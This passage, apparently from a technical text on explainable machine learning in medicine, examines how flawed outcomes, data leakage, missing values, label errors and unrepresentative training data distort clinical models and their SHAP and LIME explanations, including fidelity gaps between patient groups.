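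Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the same model is good for health insurance but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what happens to patients who get the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

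Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining may not solve the problem. The pneumonia data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which a retrained model could use to identify many of the same patients. Setting asthma's effect to zero in a finished additive model avoids this, because the other effects stay the same. Even then, the model in the invented example would predict a risk of about 10 per cent for a patient with asthma, although the risk without intensive care is 15 per cent. The training data contain no patients with asthma who went without intensive care, so that figure would have to come from another source.

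### Predicting cost instead of illness

The outcome in the training data may also measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients who need extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicts the cost of a patient's care from the previous year's insurance claims, and health systems treat the prediction as a measure of health need.

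Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 on average and care for White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

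The difference arises because less money is spent on caring for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' trust in doctors and how doctors treat them. They estimate that if Black and White patients with the same score were equally healthy, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

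A SHAP explanation of this algorithm would divide the predicted cost among the input features. If a patient had seen few specialists and this lowered the prediction, the attribution would be correct. But a nurse who took the score as a measure of need could conclude that the patient is healthy, when the patient may have had trouble getting appointments. Race could not appear in the attribution, because the algorithm doesn't use it as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem without feature attribution, by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and blood tests.

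They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome that each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
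| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have justified choosing any of them by its accuracy. But the choice of outcome to predict nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell to 7,758.

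### When the records describe the doctors

Hospital records contain information about doctors' thinking as well as patients' bodies. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, tested how much of this information laboratory tests carry. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict whether a patient would be alive three years later. For each type of test, they compared models that used the result with models that used only the timing, such as the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test.

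The timing of a medical test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 types of test where either one improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. For example, 85.4 per cent of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 per cent of those with a high one at that time. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless a patient is already ill.

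Even whether a test was ordered was associated with survival for 233 of 272 types of test. Patients who had a test ordered usually had a higher chance of death, but for 22 types they had a lower one. These included cholesterol tests, which the hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A model could therefore learn that having a cholesterol test lowers the risk of death, and an explanation would correctly show that the model had learned this.

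Agniel and colleagues argue that analysts should treat such patterns as useful signals rather than noise. That seems right for predicting survival at the same hospitals. But the hour of a blood test doesn't change a patient's health, and it would no longer help predict survival if the hospitals began testing everyone at 4 am. Each of their models used a single type of test, so the results don't show how much a model with hundreds of inputs would rely on timing.

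Researchers have mistaken such patterns for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes how a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients at first appeared to come from the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of the sicker patients. This could happen even if the glucose readings were accurate. To recognize the problem, the researchers needed to know how the hospital decided when to test.

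Sudden jumps in a model's output can also reflect human decisions. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk rose suddenly at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The jump at 86 could also be an artefact, and they propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. If it did, the pattern would be stable, but ageing would not necessarily be its cause.

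### Inputs recorded too late

Data leakage occurs when the training data include information that would not be available when someone needs the prediction. Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are especially prone to leakage because doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics as soon as they suspect sepsis. These orders can enter the record before the official time of onset, so they look like early warning signs.

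In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors had ordered antibiotics for 40 of them before the recorded onset, and for 60 of the other 950 patients. A model that uses only whether antibiotics were ordered predicts a risk of 40 per cent for patients with an order and 1.1 per cent for those without. For a patient with an order, SHAP gives the order a contribution of +35 percentage points relative to the average risk of 5 per cent.

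The explanation is accurate, and the model appears to predict most cases before they begin. But the hospital wants a warning before doctors suspect sepsis, when nobody has ordered antibiotics yet. At that point the model would predict 1.1 per cent for every patient, including the 50 who will develop sepsis.

A doctor looking at this attribution would probably recognise the problem, since antibiotics don't cause sepsis. The problem is harder to spot with lactate, because its level in the blood often rises in sepsis and a large attribution to it makes medical sense. But doctors also tend to order the test when they suspect sepsis, so a model may rely partly on the fact that someone ordered it. To find out, developers can check when staff placed each order, then retrain the model using only information from before the first sign of suspicion. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the original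 model depended on the doctors' judgement.

Researchers can directly measure how much of a model's predictive power comes from the pattern of measurements instead of their values. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists tests ordered on suspicion as a source of bias in its data and includes control analyses to measure this.

### Missing values

Sicker patients have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A missing result can therefore be a sign of good health, and how developers handle missing results affects both the model and its explanations.

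In the pneumonia data, a zero could mean that nobody had measured a value or that someone had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with a blood urea nitrogen of zero, presumably because doctors don't usually order this kidney test for patients who look healthy. 91 per cent of patients had a zero for heart rate, and none had a recorded value between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues noticed this when they examined the odd shape of the model's heart-rate graph, but they also had to know that a normal adult heart rate falls within the empty range.

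Errors like these can affect SHAP through both the model and the background data, which often come from the training data. If the background data come from these records, SHAP explains a heart rate of 130 by comparing it mostly with heart rates of zero.

Developers often fill in missing values with estimates, a step called imputation. The simplest method uses the average of the recorded values, and it can move attribution from one correlated input to another. Suppose creatinine and urea, two blood measures of kidney function, have a correlation of ρ. Only creatinine affects a risk score, with a true weight of 1, and the values are standardised so that each average is 0. If a share m of the creatinine values is missing at random and the developers fill them with the average, a linear model trained on plenty of data has the weights

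creatinine weight = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − (1 − m)ρ²)

urea weight = mρ / (1 − (1 − m)ρ²)

When no values are missing, the weights for creatinine and urea are 1 and 0. When the two have a correlation of 0.8 and 40 per cent of the creatinine values are missing, the weights are 0.58 and 0.52. Urea then receives almost half of the attribution because it helps the model predict the outcome for patients without a creatinine result.

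Developers can instead estimate each missing creatinine value from the patient's urea. This returns the linear model's weights to 1 and 0 but introduces a different problem. The table shows the SHAP contributions for two patients with urea one standard deviation above average.

| Method | Creatinine measured at 1: creatinine, urea | Creatinine missing: creatinine, urea |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with the average | 0.58, 0.52 | 0, 0.52 |
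| Estimate from urea | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0 |

In the bottom right cell, the explanation attributes the patient's higher score to a creatinine result that doesn't exist. The creatinine value was imputed entirely from urea, so explaining the imputation and the model together would attribute the 0.8 to urea. At the very least, an explanation should mark which values are estimates.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, measured how much imputation (filling in missing values) changes SHAP values. They deleted 20 to 80 per cent of the values in several datasets at random, imputed them by different methods, and compared the resulting SHAP values with those from a linear regression on the complete data. On Californian house prices with 60 per cent missing, filling in averages gave a lower prediction error than DIMV, which estimates missing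 values from the other inputs (0.253 against 0.270). But averages gave a much higher squared error in the SHAP values (0.134 against 0.076), so choosing between the two methods by prediction error alone would have produced worse explanations.

They also report that XGBoost, which can handle missing values without imputation, gave SHAP values much further from the reference. This comparison is hard to interpret because the reference is a linear model, and boosted trees would probably have different SHAP values even with no data missing. The missing values may therefore explain only part of the difference. Comparing XGBoost with and without missing values would show how much.

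*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* used the same XGBoost set-up to predict wine quality from data with and without missing values. After the researchers deleted 40 per cent of the data at random and filled the gaps with averages, the model drastically underestimated the importance of alcohol, the most important input, and its prediction error rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Multiple imputation, which fills in the data many times with different plausible values and combines the results, kept the error at 0.42.

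Filling in missing values only once also hides the uncertainty about them. In 1,000 simulations, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for SHAP importance after a single imputation contained the correct value less than 95 per cent of the time. Multiple imputation usually came closer to 95 per cent. A hospital that retrains its model on one filled-in dataset may therefore overestimate how stable its explanations are.

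An input's importance can also differ between patients whose values were measured and those whose values were estimated, or imputed. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) used XGBoost to compare these groups for the two most important inputs in each of its datasets. On average, an input was half as important when its value was imputed, and many inputs were a tenth as important. However, the difference was not statistically significant with one of the two imputation methods.

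Imputing missing values does not always change the main conclusions. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which presents a dementia risk score based on the UK Biobank health study, first filled each gap with a random value unrelated to the participant. This removes any information carried by the fact that a value is missing. It then retrained the model without imputation and compared the importance of the 38 inputs. The same six inputs, including age and genetic risk, stayed at the top. The largest change was for length of mobile phone use, which fell from 25th to 34th.

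Imputation can also affect the explanation of one prediction more than another made from the same data. In *Mission imputable*, the ranking of inputs for diagnosing COVID-19 was consistent with and without imputation, but the ranking for predicting which patients would deteriorate changed slightly. Repeating the explanation with another way of handling missing data is therefore a useful check, though both methods could produce the same wrong explanation.

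### Random errors in the outcome

Some patients' recorded outcomes are wrong. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared automatically extracted pneumonia records with a carefully checked version. The two were close overall, but errors in a minority of the automatically extracted cases changed the mortality rate substantially.

Errors that are unrelated to the patient's characteristics weaken every effect. If a is the share of true cases recorded as healthy and b is the share of healthy patients recorded as cases, the relation is

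recorded risk = b + (1 − a − b) × true risk

If a is 20 per cent and b is 5 per cent, a true difference in risk of 20 percentage points becomes 15 points in the recorded data. If a model fits the recorded risks exactly, SHAP contributions measured in percentage points all shrink by a quarter, and the inputs keep the same order.

With limited data, the ranking of inputs by importance becomes less reliable because the differences in importance shrink while much of the random variation remains. By Caraker and colleagues' formula, if the difference between two inputs shrank by a quarter and the variation between models stayed the same, keeping the same reliability would require averaging about 78 per cent more models.

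Flexible models can also learn the errors. Suppose that nobody in a group of patients has the disease, but 5 per cent are recorded as having it. If a decision tree divides the group into leaves of five patients, each leaf has a 23 per cent chance of containing at least one false case, and the tree would then predict a risk of 20 per cent or more for that leaf. In a leaf of 500 patients, the predicted risk would usually be between 3 and 7 per cent. SHAP would attribute the high risk in a small leaf to whichever inputs define it, and another sample with different errors would give different attributions. Larger leaves or fewer splits reduce this effect.

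Errors that are more common in some groups of patients than in others are more dangerous because they create false effects. Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of both men and women, but doctors miss 40 per cent of cases in women and 10 per cent in men. The recorded rates are then 6 per cent for women and 9 per cent for men, so a model that fits the records accurately learns that being female lowers the risk. More records would make this attribution more stable but wouldn't make it true. Finding the error would take a second source of diagnoses, such as experts who re-examine a sample of patients without knowing the original result.

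### Rare outcomes

When an outcome is rare, even a large training set contains little information about it. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 patients have a serious reaction to a drug, and a tenth of the patients have a gene variant that makes no difference. On average, 10 of the 1,000 patients with the variant will have a reaction, but the number in any one sample will typically be between 4 and 16. The variant could therefore appear to cut or raise the risk by more than half. If 30 per cent of patients had the reaction, the rate among those with the variant would typically be between 27 and 33 per cent, and the variant would rarely seem important.

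Developers often respond by balancing the data, either discarding patients without the outcome or copying those with it. This also changes the attributions. A factor that doubles the odds of the reaction adds about 1 percentage point to a risk of 1 per cent, but 17 points if balancing has raised the starting risk to 50 per cent. The larger figure is correct for the model but greatly exaggerates the effect on an actual patient's risk. Attributions measured in log-odds avoid this distortion, because balancing the data for an otherwise accurate model shifts the baseline without changing the factor's effect.

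Copying can also make explanations look more stable than they are. If developers copy the records of the 100 patients with reactions until there are 9,900, the data still cover only 100 such patients. New training samples drawn from these records will almost never leave out any of those patients, so the retrained models and their explanations will differ too little. Developers need to sample the patients before copying their records.

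## What happens when the training set does not represent the patients?

When a training set does not represent the patients, predictions tend to be less accurate for groups with few records, such as an ethnic group with only 200 of the 10,000. Separately, explanations can match the model less closely for these groups than for everyone else.

### The fidelity gap

The fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, first compute the fidelity for each group:

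Q_g = average over the people i in group g of agreement( f(xᵢ), E(xᵢ) )

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for person i, and E(xᵢ) is the prediction given by the explanation, such as the output of LIME's linear surrogate. In the simplest version, agreement is 1 if both predictions fall on the same side of the decision threshold and 0 if they don't. For two groups,

mean fidelity gap = | Q₁ − Q₂ |

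With more than two groups, the fidelity gap is the average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups. A second measure, the maximum gap, is overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity.

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model for 98 per cent of the 950 patients in one group and 60 per cent of the 50 patients in another. The overall fidelity looks excellent at 96.1 per cent, but the mean gap is 38 percentage points and the maximum gap is 36.1. If the two agreement rates were swapped, the mean gap would still be 38 points, but the maximum gap would be only 1.9.

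A gap can mislead anyone who uses explanations to check a model for bias. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

difference between groups in E = difference between groups in f + difference between groups in the average error of E

where the first two differences are between average predictions. If a model predicts an average risk of 20 per cent for both women and men, but the surrogate's predictions for women are 5 points too high on average, an auditor who reads only the surrogate will find a bias that the model does not have. An error in the other direction could hide a real one.

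### How a mismatch could produce a gap

Under-representation affects a global surrogate directly, because the surrogate minimises its average error over all patients and a group with 5 per cent of them has little influence on it. LIME fits a new surrogate for each patient, so a group's size affects the surrogate mainly through its effect on the black-box model. If the training set has few records from a group, a flexible model's predictions may vary more irregularly for those patients, and LIME's linear surrogate will then fit those predictions less well.

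Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, but the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. If a training set has no women with severe kidney disease, the data don't determine the model's predictions for them. A flexible model can make arbitrary predictions for these patients, as it can for the unrealistic cases that LIME and SHAP create.

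Concept shift is a difference between groups, places or times in how the outcome depends on the inputs. Suppose a blood marker runs from 0 to 1, and the risk of a disease is 0.2 + 0.4 × marker in women and 0.6 − 0.4 × marker in men. A linear model with the marker as its only input, trained on equal numbers of women and men with the same distribution of marker values, predicts a risk of 0.4 for everyone. LIME would give the marker a weight of zero. This describes the model accurately for both sexes, so the fidelity gap is zero, even though the marker is associated with higher risk in women and lower risk in men.

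A flexible model with more inputs could infer a patient's sex from height and haemoglobin and learn both relations. It would describe the patients more accurately, but its predictions would depend on an interaction that LIME's straight line cannot show. A hospital could make the explanations equally faithful to the model for both sexes by returning to the linear model, but they would be equally wrong about the patients.

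Omitting a variable can produce what looks like concept shift. Suppose smoking lowers lung function and also raises the risk of cancer directly, and one group has lower lung function because its members are shorter. Among people with the same low reading, the shorter group contains a smaller share of smokers, because height accounts for some of the low readings. If the data don't record smoking or height, the same reading goes with a lower cancer risk in the shorter group.

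### A simulation with known causes

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested all four mechanisms on simulated data. Each of the 20,000 cases had a group label A (0 for disadvantaged, 1 for advantaged), two inputs, C and L, and a yes-or-no outcome. L depended on both A and C. In most experiments, the risk of the outcome was 10 per cent on one side of a boundary and 90 per cent on the other.

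They trained logistic regression and a neural network with hidden layers of 50, 100 and 200 units on 70 per cent of the cases. They then used LIME, with 1,000 altered copies per case, to explain the predictions for the rest. They repeated everything with five random seeds, and in three of the experiments they compared models with and without the group as an input.

They varied representation by reducing the disadvantaged group's share of the training set from 50 to 5 per cent. They created covariate shift by removing the group's training cases with low values of L, until the remaining cases covered only 20 per cent of the range of L in the test data. They created concept shift by changing the effect of L on the outcome in the disadvantaged group. The table gives the mean fidelity gap in the most extreme setting of each experiment.

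| Condition | Network without group | Network with group | Logistic regression without group | Logistic regression with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group is 5% of training set | 0.19% | 0.52% | 0.23% | 1.60% |
| Covariate shift, 20% overlap | 0.84% | 4.46% | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| Strong concept shift | 27.63% | 5.92% | 0.04% | 0.55% |

The fourth experiment left C out of the model. When C had its strongest direct effect on the outcome, the network's gap was 1.55 per cent without C and 0.09 per cent with it. For logistic regression, the gap was under 0.1 per cent with or without C.

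The network's largest gap was 27.63 per cent under concept shift, without the group variable, and 4.46 per cent under covariate shift, with the variable. In their overview, Mhasawade and colleagues give 4.52 per cent for covariate shift and report a gap of 1.6 per cent for the network in the sample share experiment. In their detailed results, the 1.6 per cent is for logistic regression with the group variable, and the network's gap in the same setting is 0.52 per cent. The more complex model therefore did not have the larger gap in every experiment.

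Including the group variable helps when group affects the outcome even after the other inputs are known. In the first two experiments it had no such effect, and Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that models given the variable learned a false association between group and outcome when the group's training cases were few or unusual. With concept shift, group did affect the outcome, and giving the network the variable cut the gap by more than 20 points.

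In the concept-shift experiment, the training and test cases came from the same population and the researchers did not remove anyone, so an unrepresentative training set does not explain the result. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not have supplied the missing variable. The network could still partly infer the group, because L was typically 0.7 higher in the advantaged group for the same value of C. A network that does this has to switch between two rules as L changes, and because LIME's copies vary L, they would cross from one rule to the other.

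The "low" setting has no concept shift, since L has an effect of +0.5 on the score in both groups. In the "moderate" setting the effect reverses to −0.5 in the disadvantaged group, yet the gap for the network without the group variable was only 3.70 per cent. The gap reached 27.63 per cent when the effect was −1.5.

The choice of coefficients probably contributed to that jump. In the disadvantaged group, L rises by 0.3 for each unit of C. In the strongest setting, one unit of C adds 0.5 to the score and the accompanying rise in L subtracts 0.45, so the two almost cancel. Most of the group therefore lies close to the boundary where the risk jumps from 10 to 90 per cent, and a small error in the surrogate is enough to change the predicted class. Other coefficients could give a much smaller gap, so 27.6 per cent is a poor guide to the usual effect of concept shift.

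The design may also explain the small effect of sample share. Five per cent of 14,000 training cases is 700, which is plenty for a model with two or three inputs. A hospital might have only 50 patients from a group to train a model with 40 inputs.

### The same tests on income data

Mhasawade and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they repeated the experiments on real data. They used the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark in which a model predicts whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because men's incomes were harder to predict. The network was right for about 78 per cent of men and 91 per cent of women.

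| Change to the model | Network's mean gap | Logistic regression's mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out sex | 7.8% → 6.7% | 6.3% → 4.6% |
| Leaving out nationality | 8.3% → 7.0% | 1.7% → 1.3% |

In the simulation, leaving out the group variable under concept shift raised the network's gap, as did leaving out C. On Adult, however, leaving out sex or nationality lowered it. Mhasawade and colleagues nevertheless describe the Adult results for concept shift and omitted variables as consistent with the simulation. Their main text also makes the gaps look smaller than they are. It gives 2.5 and 2.2 per cent for the network with and without the sex variable, figures that their tables list as maximum gaps.

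Covariate shift gave mixed results too. Training began with men who worked short weeks and gradually added men with longer hours until the data covered the whole range. The gap fell from 4.61 to 2.94 per cent for the network without sex as an input, as the simulation would suggest, but rose from 0.50 to 2.93 per cent for the network that included it. These are probably maximum gaps as well. Raising the share of men from 5 to 50 per cent of the training set reduced the gap for logistic regression but hardly changed it for the network that included sex.

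Nobody knows how strongly nationality affects income in these data once the other inputs are known, or how much the effect of working hours differs between the sexes. The simulation shows that each mechanism can produce a gap, but the Adult results show that a developer can't predict from the mechanism alone whether adding or removing an input will help.

### Intensive care, bar exams and re-offending

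Balagopalan and colleagues measured gaps on Adult and three other datasets without changing who was in them. One, from the MIMIC database of intensive-care records, was used to predict which patients would die. The other two were used to predict who would pass the US bar exam and who would re-offend. They trained logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer on half of each dataset, left sex and race out of the inputs, and used LIME with 5,000 copies per case. The last column shows the results of training the network on equal numbers from each group, which they obtained by duplicating records at random.

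| Data | Records | Groups | Logistic regression | Network | Network, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | sex | 2.4% | 20.6% | 19.1% |
| Bar exam | 20,427 | race (five groups) | 1.5% | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC deaths | 21,139 | sex | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Re-offending | 6,150 | race (two groups) | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.6% |

Almost any explanation would have produced small gaps between men and women on the clinical data, because the network predicted survival for 92 per cent of the MIMIC test records. An explanation that ignored the model and always predicted survival would agree with the network 92 per cent of the time. Its gap would equal the difference in how often the network predicts death for men and for women, which was 2.0 points. The same calculation gives 1.4 points for logistic regression. The gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues observed, 1.4 and 1.1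 points, are slightly smaller, so they don't show that LIME explained the predicted deaths equally well for both sexes.

On the Adult dataset, the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure of agreement. The network's gap was 20.6 points for classification at a threshold of 50 per cent, but 3.0 points when Balagopalan and colleagues measured how well the surrogate's predictions separated the people whom the model classed as high earners from the rest. Many of the surrogates may have ordered people correctly but placed them on the wrong side of the threshold. This fault is serious if the explanation is meant to account for a yes-or-no decision, but much less so if readers care about the order.

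For a network trained on the Adult data without sex as an input, Balagopalan and colleagues found a mean fidelity gap of 20.6 per cent, while Mhasawade and colleagues found 6.7 per cent. The network with the smaller gap had three hidden layers and the other had one, which is the opposite of what one would expect if complexity alone caused gaps. But the studies also differed in the number of LIME copies and the mix of people in the training set. A published fidelity gap therefore depends on the whole set-up, and a hospital can't assume that its own model will have the same gap.

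Balancing the groups by copying records reduced the network's gap by almost half on the bar-exam data but barely reduced it on Adult. The gaps on the MIMIC and re-offending data grew, though the increases could be due to chance. Copying records adds no new people, and it doesn't remove a difference between groups in how the outcome depends on the inputs, because the group's own records already contain that difference.

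Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to improve the explanations. They fitted each LIME surrogate, found the copies it misclassified, and refitted it with more weight on those copies. For networks, this reduced the gap on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one or two points remained on Adult. It made no difference on the re-offending data.

The smallest group in a dataset does not always get the worst explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues tested two kinds of global surrogate, a sparse decision tree and an additive model that gives each input its own curve, on two kinds of black-box model and four datasets. Across the 16 combinations, the majority group got the worst explanations in seven, the smallest group in six, and a group in between in three. On MIMIC, the less common sex got the worst explanations in every combination.

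The worst-served group for LIME on Adult can be inferred from the two gap measures. With two groups, the maximum gap equals the mean gap multiplied by the share of people outside the worst-served group. The network's maximum gap was 6.9 per cent and its mean gap 20.6 per cent, so about a third of people were outside that group. The worst-served group was therefore the majority, which in this dataset is men. A developer who checked only under-represented groups would have missed this disparity.

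When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only ten MIMIC inputs that were nearly useless for guessing a patient's sex, the accuracy gaps for the global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 per cent. This drop may overstate the benefit of reducing information about group membership, because these models predicted death for only about 3 per cent of patients. An explanation could therefore agree with them on almost every patient by always predicting survival. By the measure that does not depend on a threshold, the gap was still as high as 6.6 per cent for decision trees.

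How much a gap harms people is largely unknown. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. They estimated that a large gap would lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. Under their assumptions, even a 30-point gap between women and men lowers the accuracy of decisions for the worse-served sex by only about 0.8 of a percentage point if the model is right 95 per cent of the time. They took the officer's success rate with good explanations from a study of people judging beer reviews, and assumed a rate for poor explanations that seemed reasonable to them. The simulation therefore gives little support to any estimate of harm in a hospital, large or small.

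### Does LIME favour logistic regression?

LIME's surrogate is linear, so it should match logistic regression better than a network, and Balagopalan and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the smaller gaps. Fidelity here measures how well the surrogate's predictions separate the model's two predicted classes. On three of their datasets, it was higher for logistic regression, at least 99.9 per cent compared with 93.5 to 99.0 per cent for the networks. On MIMIC, however, it was lower for logistic regression, at 84.2 per cent compared with 92.6 per cent for the network.

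Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, but LIME fits a straight line to the predicted risk. Suppose the model gives a patient log-odds of −4, a risk of 1.8 per cent, and LIME's altered copies of that patient have log-odds of −6, −4 and −2. Their risks are 0.2, 1.8 and 11.9 per cent. The best straight line gives the patient a risk of 4.7 per cent, more than twice the model's prediction. The curve of risk against log-odds is sharpest at low risks, and most of the MIMIC patients had a low predicted risk, which may be why LIME did badly on that dataset. A linear explainer tends to suit a linear model, but how much depends on where the patients lie on the curve.

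### Why SHAP had no gap

SHAP's fidelity gap was zero for every model and dataset that Balagopalan and colleagues tested, because the sum rule makes E(x) equal to f(x) for every person in every group. The test checks the explanation only at the patient's own values, so SHAP would also pass on the bleeding model, even though SHAP's contributions there don't show what would happen if the patient stopped the drug.

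Doctors usually see only the top few inputs, and the sum rule does not guarantee that such a shortened explanation matches the model's output. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of inputs, gaps between groups appeared for SHAP, and the gaps for both SHAP and LIME tended to be larger with fewer inputs.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used a measure on which SHAP can fail. They left the five inputs that an explanation ranked highest unchanged, added a little random noise to all the others, and recorded how far the predicted probability moved:

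prediction gap = average of | f(x) − f(x with noise in the other inputs) |

A large change in the prediction suggests that the explanation missed an input that mattered. The comparison covered six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on logistic regression and a three-layer network. The data described German loan applicants, school pupils and US defendants, so none of it was clinical.

On this measure, the groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 comparisons, including three of the six for SHAP. Seven of the 11 involved networks and four involved logistic regression. Dai and colleagues conclude that differences are more likely with complex models, but a split of seven to four, out of 18 comparisons each, could easily be chance. With their other measures, such as stability, they found 30 significant differences in 162 comparisons. If no real differences existed, a 5 per cent test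 would still produce about eight significant results.

A poor score on this measure can also come from the model rather than the explanation. In logistic regression, the gradient ranks the inputs by their weights for every person, so a gradient explanation always gives the right order. When Dai and colleagues compared gradient explanations with the true weights, they found no difference between groups. Yet on the loan data, the prediction gap for the same explanations differed significantly between men and women. A likely reason is that a small change in log-odds changes a risk of 50 per cent about five times as much as a risk of 5 per cent. A group with more predictions near 50 per cent then gets a worse score, however good its explanations are.

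### The comparison behind a SHAP value

An unrepresentative training set can distort a SHAP explanation even if the model is right about every patient, because developers usually take the background data from the training set.

Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds of a complication for each year of age. The developers trained it at a hospital where the patients' average age was 50. A clinic for the elderly, where the average is 75, now uses it for a 70-year-old patient.

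contribution against the training hospital = 0.05 × (70 − 50) = +1.0

contribution against the clinic = 0.05 × (70 − 75) = −0.25

Age multiplies the patient's odds by 2.7 in the first explanation and lowers them by about a fifth in the second. The predicted risk is the same in both because the baseline moves by 1.25 log-odds in the opposite direction. If the patient's blood pressure contributes +0.4 log-odds against either background, age is the most important input in the first explanation and blood pressure is in the second.

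Both explanations are faithful to the model, but they compare the patient with different groups. The first explains why this patient's risk differs from the average at a hospital the clinic's doctors may never have seen, while the second compares the patient with others at the same clinic. With the developers' background data, the average patient at the clinic gets +1.25 for age, so age would appear near the top of almost every chart and would hardly help doctors decide whom to watch more closely.

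The same thing can happen to groups within one hospital. Women typically have lower haemoglobin than men. If the background data mixes the sexes, a level that is normal for a woman appears low, and SHAP assigns it a contribution. That contribution would be close to zero if the background contained only women. A mixed background is reasonable if low haemoglobin carries the same risk in both sexes, but it may lead a doctor to look for anaemia where there is none.

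A clinic can replace the background data with its own records without retraining the model. If the model has no interactions between inputs, this shifts a given input's contribution by the same amount for every patient, so the clinic can update the explanations by subtracting a constant. Interactions can make the shift differ between patients, in which case the clinic would have to recompute the explanations.

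### When a model moves to another hospital

A new hospital may differ from the one that supplied the training data in its patients, its record-keeping and the relations between inputs and outcome, all at once. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, using a model that predicts a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital patients. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a survey of medical uses of explanation methods, reports that the researchers trained boosted trees at one site in a network of twelve US healthcare systems, using diagnoses, procedures, laboratory tests, drugs and vital signs. They then tested the model at six other sites and compared it with models refitted on each site's own data.

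They also used SHAP to see how the effects of the ten most important inputs on predictions of moderate to severe kidney injury changed. The model was likely to perform worse at a new site than a model refitted there, and larger performance gaps generally occurred alongside significant differences in the importance of inputs. An explanation that doctors had checked at the first hospital might therefore not describe which inputs mattered at the next one.

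SHAP values can differ between hospitals for several reasons. If the hospitals use the same fitted model, the values can differ only because the patients or the background data differ. If each hospital refits the model, the values may also differ because the relationship between the inputs and kidney injury varies by hospital, or because refitting changes how credit is divided between correlated inputs. Refitting the model several times at each hospital would show how much the values vary from refitting alone. Only differences well beyond that variation would suggest that the hospitals differ.

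Song and colleagues also tried to infer the loss of performance from a measure of how different the patients were. They adapted the maximum mean discrepancy, whose usual form is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where k scores the similarity of two patients, x and x′ come from the training hospital, and y and y′ come from the new one. It is zero when patients resemble those at the other hospital as much as they resemble those at their own. If the similarity score uses only the inputs, this formula detects covariate shift and misses concept shift. Two hospitals could have identical patients on paper and still differ in how often a given drug harms the kidneys, perhaps because one of them monitors doses more closely.

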